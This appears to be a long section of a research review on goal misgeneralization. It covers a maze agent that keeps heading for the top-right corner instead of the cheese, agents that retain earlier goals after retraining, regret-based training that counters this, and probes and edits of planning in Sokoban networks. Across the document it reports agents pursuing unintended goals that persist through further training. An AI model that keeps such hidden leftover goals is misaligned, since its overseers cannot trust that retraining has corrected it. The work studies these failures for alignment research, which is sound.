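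### A lean with no part of its own

Channel 121 leads the mouse to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, so removing it to get rid of the lean would also remove a signal that the mouse uses to find cheese. The additive model of a fork treats the lean and the target's pull as separate terms, but at this layer, at least, it may not be possible to remove the lean and keep the pull.

A network has to combine its reasons for moving before it outputs a single set of action probabilities, so we should expect shared signals near the output, even though a tendency might still be separate earlier in the network. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They found direction channels that mostly pass on a decision made elsewhere. Four channels, one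 per direction, mark the next move at the player's square, and four more spread this information across the board for the final layers. Editing these two groups changed the agent's move in 98.9% and 99.7% of attempts, but other channels stored the longer plan.

Channel 121 may have a similar role, since its high values also occur only around the mouse. If so, the corner's influence enters at an earlier layer, and the channel only passes it on.

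Betley proposes instead that many components push the agent, some toward the cheese and some toward the corner, and that the final layers combine these pushes and select the action with the stronger total. A commenter compared this to shard theory, which describes an agent as a collection of influences that become active in different contexts.

The results are also consistent with the network having already chosen between the cheese and the corner by the last convolutional layer. When channel 121 was high, the mouse went up 95% of the time, so competing signals rarely overrode it, although selecting only strong signals would also produce this result. An experimenter could test this at forks where the cheese is up and the corner is to the right. If channels 121 and 73 are both high there, the final layers are resolving the conflict, but if only one is high, earlier layers have probably resolved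 it.

Betley also tried zeroing 16 important channels at once in one of his original mazes. The action probabilities changed a lot, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. He concluded that the information is spread over many channels, but he considered zeroing a poor test because zero is a normal value for some channels and not for others. Channel 7, for example, ranges from about 20 to 55, so setting it to zero gives the final layers an input they never normally receive.

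Taufeeque and colleagues used a gentler method, erasing only what a channel had carried over from the previous step and letting the network recompute the rest from the current picture. The maze network has no memory, so the closest substitute there would be to resample a channel's values from another maze. In the Sokoban network, removing the stored information from 37 channels that held the plan lowered the share of puzzles solved by 41.3%, while doing the same to 37 others lowered it by 10.5%. A similar comparison in the maze network would show whether zeroing channel 121 does more than zeroing any other active channel.

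### Which habit came first

In a footnote, Betley offers what he calls a wild guess about why these signals sometimes point to the corner. The mouse may first have learned to go to the top-right corner as a substitute for the cheese, then started learning to go to the cheese itself. Training would then have stopped once the mouse succeeded every time, before the old goal had completely disappeared.

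The guess is plausible, but more training on the same mazes might not have removed the old goal, because the two habits rarely conflicted there.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, observed a similar order of learning in a simpler game. Their mouse moves on an 11 by 11 grid with no inner walls. In the main experiments, the cheese appeared at a random position in 40 to 70% of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. The mouse first learned to move up or left with equal probability, whatever the picture showed. In many runs, it then headed for the corner and took the cheese only if it could do so on the way. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese. Some runs skipped the middle stage.

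This supports the first half of Betley's guess, that a habit of heading for the corner can come before cheese-seeking. It doesn't support the second half, because these agents ended up going to the cheese wherever it was. Unlike Betley's mouse, they had often lost reward in training by heading for the corner.

Elliott and colleagues also question the assumption that later policies mostly refine and add to earlier ones. They argue that a new stage can involve a fundamentally different algorithm, so an early habit need not leave any trace. Their evidence is a measure of complexity based on how freely the parameters can vary without losing reward. In 25 runs, its average rose from 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third. But a network that kept its earlier algorithm and added to it could also become more complex, so the increase is consistent with either explanation.

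Within the last stage, the measure gradually fell while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. So training can continue to simplify a network after its behaviour has settled, which might remove leftovers that don't reduce reward. One could look for such leftovers by repeating Betley's one-wall comparison on copies of the maze network saved throughout training. If channel 121 already meant "up" at the stage when the mouse only went to the corner, cheese-seeking was probably built on signals that first served corner-seeking.

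## Agents trained on a second goal or on more varied levels

In Elliott and colleagues' experiments, agents lost their early habits while the rule for earning reward stayed the same. Brown and Young changed the goal partway through training, which tests more directly what an agent keeps from an earlier goal.

### Training on one object, then another

Brown and Young's mazes are 8 by 8 grids in which each cell is a wall with probability 0.2. The program discards any maze with sealed-off cells and puts the agent and a goal object in random open cells. In training, the object had one of three colours and one of four shapes, which made 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on a single goal and 96 on two goals in turn, with 3 million steps per goal. The full set of 298 agents also includes some that trained with a distractor, a second object that earned no reward.

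After training, each agent faced two objects at once. One new colour and two new shapes brought the total to 24 objects, or 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

The scores that Brown and Young give to objects are Elo scores, the kind of rating that chess players have:

chance of A over B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400))

An episode can also end with the agent at neither object, so "neither" counts as a third object with its score fixed at zero. Suppose the agent reaches A in 60 episodes, B in 20 and neither in 20. A's win rate against B is 75% (60 of 80), as is its win rate against "neither", while B and "neither" are equally frequent. A 75% win rate corresponds to a gap of 191 points, so A scores 191 and B scores 0.

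Scores like these can fit any single pair perfectly, so the test is whether the same 24 scores fit all 276 pairs. The accuracy of about 90% mentioned earlier (89.73%) comes from fitting the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and predicting the rest. It excludes near-ties, where the rates for the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points. So each agent's choices mostly follow a single ranking of objects. This accuracy doesn't show where the ranking came from, because the predictions are based on the same agent's other choices and not on its training.

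### What remains of the first goal

Brown and Young score a feature, such as blue, by averaging the scores of all the objects that have it. In one example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. It came to value crosses but kept a strong preference for blue objects and for diamonds. An agent trained only on the red cross did not have this preference.

The same pattern held across the two-stage agents. For each feature that appeared only in the first goal, Brown and Young compared agents trained on that feature with agents whose training differed only in having another feature in its place. The agents that had once trained on the feature valued it much more. Agents trained on a wider range of features pursue more objects in general, and this comparison separates that tendency from a preference for a particular feature, such as blue.

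However, the second stage did not discourage the old preference, because these agents trained with only one object in the maze at a time. An agent learning to reach a red cross never lost reward by being attracted to blue diamonds. A harder test would put the old goal object in the maze during the second stage as an unrewarded distractor. The comparison of first-goal features excludes all agents trained with distractors.

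When the two goals share a feature, the first goal also affects what the agent learns from the second. Brown and Young describe an agent trained first on a red object that wasn't a cross, then on a red cross. Its preference for red grew stronger, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Across the agents trained in two stages, the shared feature gained value and the new feature gained less than it otherwise would have.

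The training curves suggest why. An agent's reward often fell when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but it didn't fall at all for some pairs of goals that shared a feature. An agent that already goes to anything red will reach a red cross without having learned its shape, so training does little to teach it the shape.

The order of training therefore matters when two goals share a colour. The agent often values the cross shape much less when it trains on the cross second rather than first. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

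### A model of how the preferences form

Brown and Young also built a model, called latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's preferences from the list of goals it trained on. The model tracks only ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes, instead of simulating the network's 4.8 million parameters. It changes these numbers in the direction that would earn more reward.

In a simplified version, each feature has a value, and an object's value *v* is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. The chance *p* that the agent goes to the object and not to nothing is the logistic function of *v*. Training increases the quantity

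*J* = *p* + *τ* × *h*(*p*)

where *h*(*p*) is the entropy of the choice, which is highest when *p* is 50%. Without the entropy term, *v* would keep growing forever. With it, *v* stops at 1/*τ*. Brown and Young's fitted *τ* is about 0.7, so an object's value stops at about 1.4, where the agent reaches it about 80% of the time.

If all features learn equally fast, each training step adds the same amount to both features of the current goal:

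change = (1 − *τv*) × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose an agent starts with every value at zero and trains on a red diamond. On the first step, *v* is 0 and *p* is 0.5, so the values for red and diamond each increase by 0.25. Later steps get smaller, and both values level off at 0.7.

Now the goal changes to a red cross. Its value is already 0.7 because it is red, so the first step adds only 0.11 to each feature. Training splits the remaining 0.7 equally between red and cross, so red ends at 1.05 and cross at 0.35, half of what cross would have gained without the earlier training. The table gives the final values for this and three other training histories.

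| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The simplified model reproduces all the effects described above. Blue and diamond keep their values after training on a red cross, a shared colour gains value that would otherwise have gone to the new shape, and reversing the order changes the result. But the preferences last only because the model assumes that a training step never changes the values of features the current goal lacks, so it can't explain why preferences last in real networks.

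The full model adds a matrix that lets the values of some features change faster than others during training, and lets training on one feature change the value of another. In the fitted matrix, crosses have the strongest effect of any feature. If all values start at zero, training on a red cross puts about two thirds of the object's value on its shape, while training on a red diamond puts slightly more than half on its colour. Likewise, the real agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, and the one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds.

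### How much the first goal matters

Brown and Young compared the full model with versions that leave out part of an agent's history. The table's loss column shows how far the predicted outcomes were from the observed ones, with zero being perfect. For this measure, they fitted each model only to agents with one goal and tested it on agents with two. The accuracy column shows how often models fitted to all 298 agents correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often.

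| Model | Loss on two-stage agents | Accuracy on all agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.185 | 79.0% |
| Ignores the order of the goals | 0.202 | 78.6% |
| Ignores every goal except the last | 0.264 | 71.7% |
| Gives every outcome an equal chance | 0.378 | – |

Ignoring the first goal lowers the accuracy of the predictions by about 7 percentage points. This drop probably understates the first goal's influence, because some of the 298 agents had only one goal.

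Ignoring the order worsens the model much less, by under half a percentage point. On training histories that Brown and Young had held back, the difference between these two models was smaller than either model's standard error. They concede that order explains only a small part of the variation in preferences and that the model may not fully capture it.

The paper also reports an accuracy of 87.7% for the full model, using predictions that include the chance of reaching neither object. The 79.0% is closer to what the earlier 89.73% measures. It is lower because the model predicts an agent's preferences from its training instead of from its other choices.

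Each agent comes from a single training run, and all use the same architecture and training algorithm. Brown and Young suggest that much longer training might make earlier preferences matter less. The original maze network trained more than 30 times as long as these two-stage agents.

### A preference for objects, not for a place

The scores and the latent policy gradient model cover only colours and shapes, so the study doesn't measure whether an agent favours one part of the maze. The mazes also did little to encourage such a preference, because the goal could appear in any open cell.

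A preference for blue can affect behavior only if the maze contains something blue, whereas the mouse tends to head for the top right even in mazes without cheese. So Brown and Young's results don't imply that this tendency would survive training on a new goal.

A small change to their experiment would test this directly. In the first stage, the goal object would always be in the top-right corner. In the second, a different object could appear anywhere, so a tendency to head for the corner would often reduce the agent's reward. The experimenter could then test the agent at forks, with and without a target, as described for the additive model.

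### Mixing in mazes where the corner is wrong

A single stage of training can also counter an agent's habit of going to the corner if some levels place the cheese elsewhere. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of such levels and how the training algorithm chose levels. Their "cheese in the corner" game is based on the original maze experiment, with several differences.

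| | Original maze network | Cheese in the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares, no loops | Always 13 by 13, with walls placed at random on about a quarter of the squares |
| Usual place of the cheese | Top-right 5 by 5 squares | The single top-left square |
| Starting square | Bottom-left corner | Random |
| What the network receives | A colour picture | Separate grids for the walls, the mouse and the cheese |

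Random walls leave loops, so there can be several routes to the cheese and no single decision square. They can also seal off the cheese, which happens in about 18% of the levels with cheese in the corner and about 7% of those with cheese placed at random. The cheese has its own grid, so an agent that ignores it can't be failing because the cheese is hard to make out in a small picture.

For each training run, Abdel Sadek and colleagues fixed the share of levels with randomly placed cheese. The shares ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Going to the corner and going to the cheese are different goals in nearly all of the levels with randomly placed cheese, but the same goal in the rest of the training levels.

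When few levels separate the cheese from the corner, an agent loses little return by ignoring the difference. If 1% of levels separate them and the highest possible return is 1, an agent that always goes straight to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops anywhere within 0.01 of the best possible average return could therefore end with this agent, though this doesn't show that it will.

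### Choosing levels by regret

The alternative is to train more often on levels where the agent has high regret, which is the best achievable return minus the agent's own return. Reaching the cheese earns 1, discounted by 0.999 per step as in the original game. If the cheese is ten steps away, the best return is about 0.99. A mouse that takes 20 steps has a regret of only 0.01, but one that goes to the corner and stays there has a regret of 0.99. High regret therefore mainly occurs on levels where the mouse missed cheese it could have reached. If the cheese is sealed off, no policy can earn anything, so the regret is zero.

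An agent whose regret is at most 0.01 on every possible level can't ignore cheese ten steps away, however rare such levels are in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this more generally for agents that nearly minimize their worst-case regret. But the proof assumes that the process choosing the levels can find the worst ones, and practical methods only approximate this.

They compared three ways of choosing levels:

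- Domain randomization draws each training level at random from the fixed mix.
- Prioritized level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains only on those. Between rounds of training, it draws new levels from the mix and keeps any with high enough regret.
- ACCEL does the same but also makes altered copies of the levels it has just trained on. Each copy has 12 random changes, such as an added or removed wall or a new starting square for the mouse.

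In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes to levels never moved the cheese. If it found a level with cheese away from the corner, it could make many similar ones, but it couldn't produce the first by changing a level with cheese in the corner.

Replay and ACCEL both need an estimate of the best achievable return on each level. One version used the highest return the agent had earned on that level. The other calculated the exact value from the shortest path to the cheese, which is easy in a maze but seldom possible in other environments.

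Choosing training levels by regret works better than choosing them by difficulty. When the researchers changed these methods to favour levels with the lowest return, levels with sealed-off cheese made up about 80% of the store in most runs. The agents often earned no reward to learn from, and they performed poorly even when the cheese was in the corner.

### How much corner-seeking remains

After 200 million training steps, the researchers tested each agent on levels with randomly placed cheese.

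| Method | Share of separating levels at which agents went for the cheese |
|---|---|
| Domain randomization | About 10% |
| Replay and ACCEL, with either estimate of regret | 1%, and lower for some versions |
| ACCEL with exact regret | Every share above zero, down to 0.001% |
| ACCEL with changes that can move the cheese anywhere | Every share, including 0% |

The regret methods did better because they trained agents on separating levels more often than the fixed mix did. When the mix contained 0% separating levels, neither replay nor the standard version of ACCEL had any to use.

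The threshold for domain randomization is much higher than in CoinRun, where moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure. The games differ in too many ways to tell why from this comparison, but the difference means 2% isn't a safe general rule.

How far the cheese moves in the separating levels also made little difference to agents trained by domain randomization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese in those levels within a square region around the corner and varied the region's size, up to the whole maze. The agents still did poorly at every size. By contrast, the 15 earlier networks with wider cheese regions were trained on levels that could all have cheese away from the exact corner. The share of levels where the cheese moves therefore seems to matter, as well as the distance it moves.

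To check whether the failing agents were going to the corner, the researchers gave each agent a point for its first visit there, a score they never used in training. They plot these scores but don't state the numbers. As agents got better at reaching the cheese, they visited the corner less, and all the methods worked well when the cheese was in the corner. So the agents that missed the cheese could still navigate mazes but were pursuing the wrong goal.

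A low corner score doesn't show that the mouse has lost its lean toward the corner, because a strong attraction to cheese could hide it. A strong attraction to coins could do the same in CoinRun. The score can also be above zero without any lean, because the mouse sometimes passes through the corner by chance.

The levels with sealed-off cheese would be useful to examine because the mouse can see the cheese but can't reach it, and the episode lasts the full 128 steps. If an agent that reliably reaches the cheese in other levels spends these episodes heading for the corner, it probably still has some of the old tendency. The published scores combine these levels with the rest.

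The researchers also mapped where agents fail. For each combination of training method and share of separating levels, they tested one trained agent with the cheese at 122 positions in a single maze. Agents from the more advanced methods, or with more separating levels in training, succeeded at more positions, but some still had blind spots. A lean toward the corner should produce failures mainly where the cheese and the corner lie in different directions, while a weak response to unfamiliar cheese positions could produce them anywhere. The maps are too coarse to show which explanation is right, because each position was tested for only 512 steps, which is four episodes if the mouse never finds the cheese.

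As in CoinRun, these agents trained on varied levels from the start, so the results are more about preventing the habit than removing it. To test removal more directly, one could take an agent that has already learned to go to the corner, continue its training on levels chosen by regret, and track both how often it reaches the cheese and how it behaves in mazes without cheese.

The closest evidence comes from a related game in which the cheese usually sits on a dish. The unintended goal is to reach the dish, which is an object rather than a place. When the cheese and dish were separated in 0.1% of levels, domain randomization still produced dish-seeking agents after 200 million steps, but they gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued. When such levels were even rarer, agents trained for 1.5 billion steps still did worse than those trained with most regret methods for 200 million.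 So agents can lose an established tendency with continued training, but only if levels that penalize it appear often enough.

The researchers had also given the dish an advantage, since the network received six identical grids marking it and only one marking the cheese. When they cut the dish to a single grid, all the methods became fairly resistant to the failure, even with few separating levels. An easily detected feature can therefore outweigh the intended one when training rewards both, much as crosses outweighed colours in Brown and Young's agents. A fixed corner may have a similar advantage over cheese, because an agent can learn to go there without detecting any object.

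## What kind of thing survives

At least six explanations could account for why the mouse tends to go to the top right. It might have a second goal, or it might expect the cheese to be there. It might have a habit of moving up and right, or it might not be skilled enough at navigating other routes. The edits might have missed part of the goal signal. Or the mouse might end up in the top right mainly because it always starts in the bottom left. Several of these could be true at once, and the agents in CoinRun and the newer mazes may need different explanations.

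### A second goal

Turner and his colleagues interpret the mouse's behaviour through shard theory. They think the network learned one influence that steers the mouse toward cheese and another that steers it toward the top right, and that the strength of each depends on the situation. Mini and colleagues' main evidence for this is that the layout of a maze predicts which way the mouse will go.

The training set-up provides another argument for the shard reading. When the cheese can be anywhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares, a mouse that goes to the corner and stays there will usually miss it. Corner-seeking alone would have lost reward, so the network had to learn something about cheese as well. Supporters of the shard reading conclude that the network learned several goals, none of which had to earn full reward by itself. Researchers often explain goal misgeneralization differently, by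 saying that several goals would have earned the same reward in training, so training could have produced any of them. That explanation works for a network that always had its cheese on the same corner square.

The argument shows that the network learned more than one thing. Those things don't seem to be steps in a single plan, because the mouse often leaves the path to the top right for cheese long before it gets there. A mouse that went to the top right and only then looked for cheese would also have earned nearly full reward, but it would have ignored any cheese along the way.

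A second goal explains why the mouse heads for the top right when there is no cheese, and often when a distant target attracts it only weakly. This explanation is consistent with the failure of subtracting the top-right vector only if that vector signals an open path and doesn't contain the goal. The goal can't be exactly the corner, because in some mazes the mouse settles far short of it.

A second goal, such as reaching the corner, may not be independent of the agent's main goal. If nearby cheese weakens the corner goal, then the strength of that goal depends on where the cheese is, which would make it a fallback for when the cheese is far away.

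### An expectation about where the cheese is

The mouse's only goal might be the cheese, but it might be biased about where the cheese is. The cheese was always in the top right during training, so a network could assume this without performing any worse.

Bayes' rule gives a precise version of this idea. Suppose that, before looking at the picture, an agent considers the cheese 50 times as likely to be toward the corner as beyond the other exit of a fork. It then sees something that is 200 times as likely if the cheese is beyond the other exit. The rule is

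odds after looking = odds before looking × strength of the evidence

The odds for the other exit are therefore 1/50 × 200 = 4, or an 80% chance. In logarithms, the product becomes a sum, −3.9 + 5.3 = 1.4. This is the additive model of a fork, where the evidence is the pull and the expectation is the lean. If the agent takes each exit with the probability it assigns to the cheese being there, its choices will look exactly like those of an agent with a second goal of constant strength.

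If the mouse expects cheese in the top right, that expectation would have to resist correction. The mouse sees the whole maze, so when there is no cheese, it can see that the top right is empty, yet it goes there anyway. An expectation is a more natural explanation in CoinRun, because the coin is usually off the screen and the agent can't see whether it lies to the right.

The cheese-tracking channels are weak evidence that the maze agent doesn't expect cheese in the top right corner. If these channels stored that expectation, they might have higher values there even when the cheese is elsewhere, but channel 55 has positive values only at the cheese. Later layers could still add the expectation, for example by giving less weight to a cheese signal far from the corner.

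An expectation about cheese should also affect the mouse's route only while it is looking for cheese. If further training taught the mouse to seek a different object that could be anywhere, a second goal could still draw it to the corner, but the expectation should not.

### A habit, or too little practice

A network can have a habit without having a second goal or a belief. Before the team published its results, one reader guessed how such a network might work. Some filters would detect that the mouse is near the bottom-left corner and raise the scores for "up" and "right". Others would do the same near the top-right corner, and a third group would lower the scores of moves into walls. This network would move toward the top right without representing any destination. It would also get stuck where the route runs down or left for a while, which could explain why the mouse sometimes stops partway.

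But the mouse usually manages such routes. In one of Trim and Grayston's mazes, it turned left when the way to the corner led left, which a simple preference for "up" and "right" can't explain. A habit explains the CoinRun agent's behavior much better, because the agent kept moving right even after passing through the end wall.

Lack of practice could also explain the failures. Every route that earned reward in training ended in the top right, so the mouse never had to follow a long branch leading anywhere else. It might detect the cheese and be attracted to it, yet be unable to get there. If so, it should take wrong turns in every direction when it fails. In the published examples, the mouse that missed a distant artificial target usually reached the top right instead, which also takes skill.

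In their maze game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used corner visits to distinguish a lack of skill from pursuit of the wrong goal. They made a similar check in a game where the mouse needs keys to open chests. An unintended goal is hard to define there, so they counted the keys the mouse carried. No test level had more than three chests within reach, so carrying more than three keys suggests the mouse valued keys too much. They report that the trends in this count mirror those in reward, and conclude that the failing agents could still collect keys.

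A gap in training could still make the mouse less likely to go to distant cheese, but that doesn't explain why it goes to the top right instead.

### Edits that miss part of the goal signal

Some of the apparent lean may come from the editing methods. Real cheese attracts the mouse better than any of the artificial targets, so the edits must leave something out, possibly because they change activations in a direction, or by an amount, that doesn't match how the network represents a location.

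Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* (2026) shows how steering can go wrong in a language model, Llama-3.1 8B. The researchers asked it questions such as which day comes five days after Sunday. Its activations for the seven days formed a rough circle, and so did its output probabilities, since it gave neighbouring days more probability than distant ones. A steering vector moves activations in a straight line, which cuts across the circle. Steering from Monday to Friday this way shifted some of the probability to words that aren't days. When the researchers followed the circle instead, the most likely answer passed through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday.

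They also worked backwards, searching for edits that would make the outputs follow the circle. The resulting path through the activations closely matched the one they had found from the activations alone. Goodfire reports similar results for months, letters and ages, and for a model that predicts the position of a car rolling on a hill, but none of these experiments used a maze.

The same problem could easily arise in the maze network. Suppose a channel has a peak where the cheese is, and the cheese moves ten squares to the left. Halfway along the straight line between the two sets of activations, the channel has two peaks of half the height and no peak in the middle. No picture in the game produces activations like these. Subtracting the top-right vector may also produce activations that match no possible picture, so its failure may be only weak evidence about the agent's lean toward the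 top right.

Incomplete edits explain why an artificial target can fail to attract the mouse, but not why the mouse then heads for the top right, or why it does the same in mazes without cheese when the network hasn't been edited.

### A fixed starting corner

The mouse always starts in the bottom-left corner, so if it gets far from its start, it has probably moved up, right or both. The starting position therefore explains some of the movement toward the top right.

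But starting in the bottom left doesn't explain why the unedited mouse favours squares on and near the top-right path. A mouse that never turned back and chose at random at each fork would also leave the bottom left, but it would enter dead ends about as readily as it followed that path.

The network has no memory, so it couldn't learn to move away from wherever it started, only away from the bottom-left corner. In a square maze, the top-right corner is the farthest point from the bottom left, so moving away from one and moving toward the other lead to the same place. The two tendencies would differ if the mouse started in the top-left corner, because moving right from there leads directly toward the top right but hardly increases the straight-line distance from the bottom left.

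Abdel Sadek and colleagues started their agents in random places, and many still learned to go to the corner where the cheese usually was, so this tendency doesn't require a fixed start. The mouse's fixed start could still have strengthened its tendency, or made it look stronger than it is.

### How the explanations compare

The table lists what each explanation predicts for the maze network. It separates habit from lack of practice because their predictions differ.

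| Explanation | No cheese | Target far from the top-right path | Top-right vector subtracted | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second goal | Mouse goes to the top right | Top right often wins, especially against a weak target | Weaker lean, unless the vector only signals an open path | Fits well if the goal is broader than the corner |
| Expectation about the cheese | Mouse goes where the cheese used to be | Strong signals win and weak ones lose | No change if the vector doesn't carry the expectation | Fits about as well, but has to survive seeing an empty corner |
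| Habit of moving up and right | Mouse goes up and right even where the route doesn't | Mouse fails on routes that run down or left | No change | Too simple for the maze, but fits CoinRun |
| Lack of practice | No particular destination | Mouse gets lost | No change | Can weaken the target but doesn't explain the destination |
| Incomplete edits | No prediction | Edits fail but real cheese works | No change | Explains part of the shortfall of the edits |
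| Fixed starting corner | Mouse leaves the bottom left, with no preference at forks | Long routes with many forks fail more | No change | May exaggerate the lean |
| *Observed* | Mouse favours the top-right path | Success falls with distance, and failures usually end in the top right | No decrease | |

Subtracting the top-right vector is the least useful of the three tests. Almost every explanation is consistent with the subtraction changing nothing, so that result is evidence only against the agent having a second goal that the vector directly represents.

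Targets far from the path are more informative, but every explanation predicts that they will be harder to reach, so the useful evidence is where the mouse goes when it fails. A mouse that lacks practice should get lost in various places, while one with a second goal or an expectation should go to the top right. Mazes without cheese rule out incomplete edits as the whole explanation.

The two remaining explanations, the second goal and the expectation, predict nearly the same choices. Both describe a push toward a region, and that push matters more as the cheese signal weakens. The difference between them may be little more than wording in a network that only ever sought cheese, but it becomes real once the agent seeks something else.

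Of these explanations, only a second goal fits Brown and Young's retrained agents. The goal objects could appear anywhere, so the agents had no location to expect. The agents started in random places, and nobody edited their activations. Their preference for an old colour or shape also led them to the matching object wherever it was, which a habit of moving in one direction would not do. The surviving tendency can therefore be to take an action in CoinRun, to go to a region in the original maze, or to approach a kind of object in these newer mazes.

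### A search with a replaceable goal

These explanations leave open how the network turns a target into a route. It may contain a general search, a process that can find a route to whatever target it receives. If so, one could change the agent's goal by changing only the search's input.

Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes controlling an advanced AI system by finding its internal concept for the intended goal and its search process, then pointing the search process at that concept. The proposal assumes that the system has such a concept and such a process, and Wentworth accepts that either assumption could fail.

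A commenter objected that searching is slow compared with using heuristics, which are shortcuts for deciding what to consider. A system with limited computing power might do most of its work producing ten plans and then choose the best one, so changing how it ranks them would have little effect. Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialized rules for judging whether a position is winning. If someone asked it to keep as many pawns as possible, the search would still work, but those rules would no longer help.

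Wentworth replied that many heuristics depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, for example, one can estimate the distance between two squares by measuring a straight line through the walls. This works for any start and any destination. The objector was not fully persuaded, because if a system has only ever had one goal, nothing in training discourages shortcuts that work only for that goal.

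During training, the maze mouse's destination was always in the top right region. If the mouse used a search, that search could easily have acquired shortcuts for getting there.

### How a search could acquire a lean

A* is a standard algorithm for finding routes, and it shows how an old shortcut could interfere with a new goal. It always examines the square with the lowest value of

*f* = *g* + *h*

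where *g* is the number of steps from the start to that square and *h* is the heuristic's estimate of the steps left to the goal.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The target is 6 steps away through the left exit, and the corner is 12 steps away through the right exit, with no side branches. If *h* measures the distance to the target, every square on the way to the target has *f* = 6. Squares on the way to the corner start at *f* = 8, so the search reaches the target after examining 6 squares.

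Now suppose *h* still measures the distance to the corner, as it did when the goal was there. Each step to the right adds 1 to *g* and takes 1 from *h*, so every square on the right has *f* = 12. Each step to the left adds 1 to both, so *f* starts at 14 on that side. The search examines all 12 squares on the right before any on the left, and examines 18 squares in total.

In a maze without loops, the search would eventually find the only route, so the old heuristic would slow the search but not change the destination. The agent would go the wrong way only if it had to stop searching early. With a limit of 10 squares, for example, it would never look to the left, and the most promising square it had found would be on the way to the corner. This kind of tendency should therefore shrink as the agent gets more time to search.

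A bias toward one direction could also come from an agent's value estimates. Suppose an agent looks ten steps ahead and scores each plan by adding 10 points for reaching the target to the learned value of the square where the plan ends. Because of earlier training, it values squares toward the top right at 5 and others at 2. If the target is within ten steps in the other direction, the plan that reaches it scores 12, and heading to the top right scores only 5. If the target is farther away, no plan reaches it, and the agent goes to the top right because 5 is more than 2. This agent would pursue nearby cheese and miss distant cheese, much as the mouse does.

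The other explanations can also produce that resemblance, so it doesn't show which one is right. The experiments on the maze network don't demonstrate a search. Replacing a target signal sends the mouse somewhere else, which shows that later layers use the signal, but they could convert it into a move without comparing routes. The network also has no memory and only 15 convolutional layers, so it can't keep extending a plan from one step to the next.

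As in CoinRun, the agent doesn't use this network's value estimate to choose its moves, so the estimate couldn't bias a search in the way just described. A search could have its own internal values, but researchers would have to find them separately.

A tendency could also survive a change of goal if it lies outside the agent's search. Wentworth thinks people can direct their thinking at almost any task but mostly act from stored responses. If a trained agent had both a search and stored responses, changing the search's goal might leave the stored responses unchanged.

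### Planning in Sokoban networks

Researchers have found better evidence of planning in networks that play Sokoban. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that a planner must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. Their network has a memory and runs its three main layers three times before each move, so it can keep working on a plan as the game goes on.

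To find the plans, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it later and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off that square and in which direction. Both did much better than probes that received only the picture of the board. The predictions usually joined up into routes that extended forward from boxes and backward from targets, and the network sometimes abandoned a route that was blocked. The plans became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

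The researchers then edited the plans, using the vectors that the probe had learned for each of its answers. In one set of levels, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one. At every step, the researchers added the vector for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route. They also added the vector for a direction at the start of the long route, until the agent got there. In another set of levels, they did the same for a box that the agent could push along either route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

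| Layer edited | Agent walks the long route | Same, untrained probe | Box takes the long route | Same, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did better on average than the untrained probes at every layer, though the untrained results varied widely, with standard deviations of up to about 38 percentage points. This is good evidence that the plans affect what the agent does. Unlike the edits to the maze network, which changed the destination, these edits changed the route to a goal. The boxes and targets stayed where they were, so the results aren't evidence for a replaceable goal.

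These success rates also can't show whether a network has a fixed preference for one direction. Bush and colleagues made 25 levels of each type and used eight versions of each, created by rotating and reflecting the board. This is a sensible way to keep such a preference from distorting the average, but it also hides the preference. If an edit worked 100% of the time when the long route led up and 80% when it led down, the average would be 90%, the same as if it worked 90% of the time in both directions. Separate success rates for each orientation would show the difference.

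Taufeeque and colleagues found biases inside a network of the same type. The network extends a planned path more strongly in a straight line than around a turn, so it tends to turn only when it can't go straight. When two directions compete at a square, the stronger one suppresses the other. The connections that sustain "down" are stronger than those that sustain "right", which breaks the tie between two equally good routes.

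The network's internal values also differ from its reward. Every step reduces the reward by 0.1 points, so a longer route should have a lower value, but the activations that represent a route don't reflect its length. The network usually chooses the shorter route because that one connects to the target sooner. To show this, Taufeeque and colleagues started it with two partly completed plans, for routes of 13 and 7 steps, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route. When they left the longer plan three squares short and the shorter plan two squares short, it chose the shorter route.

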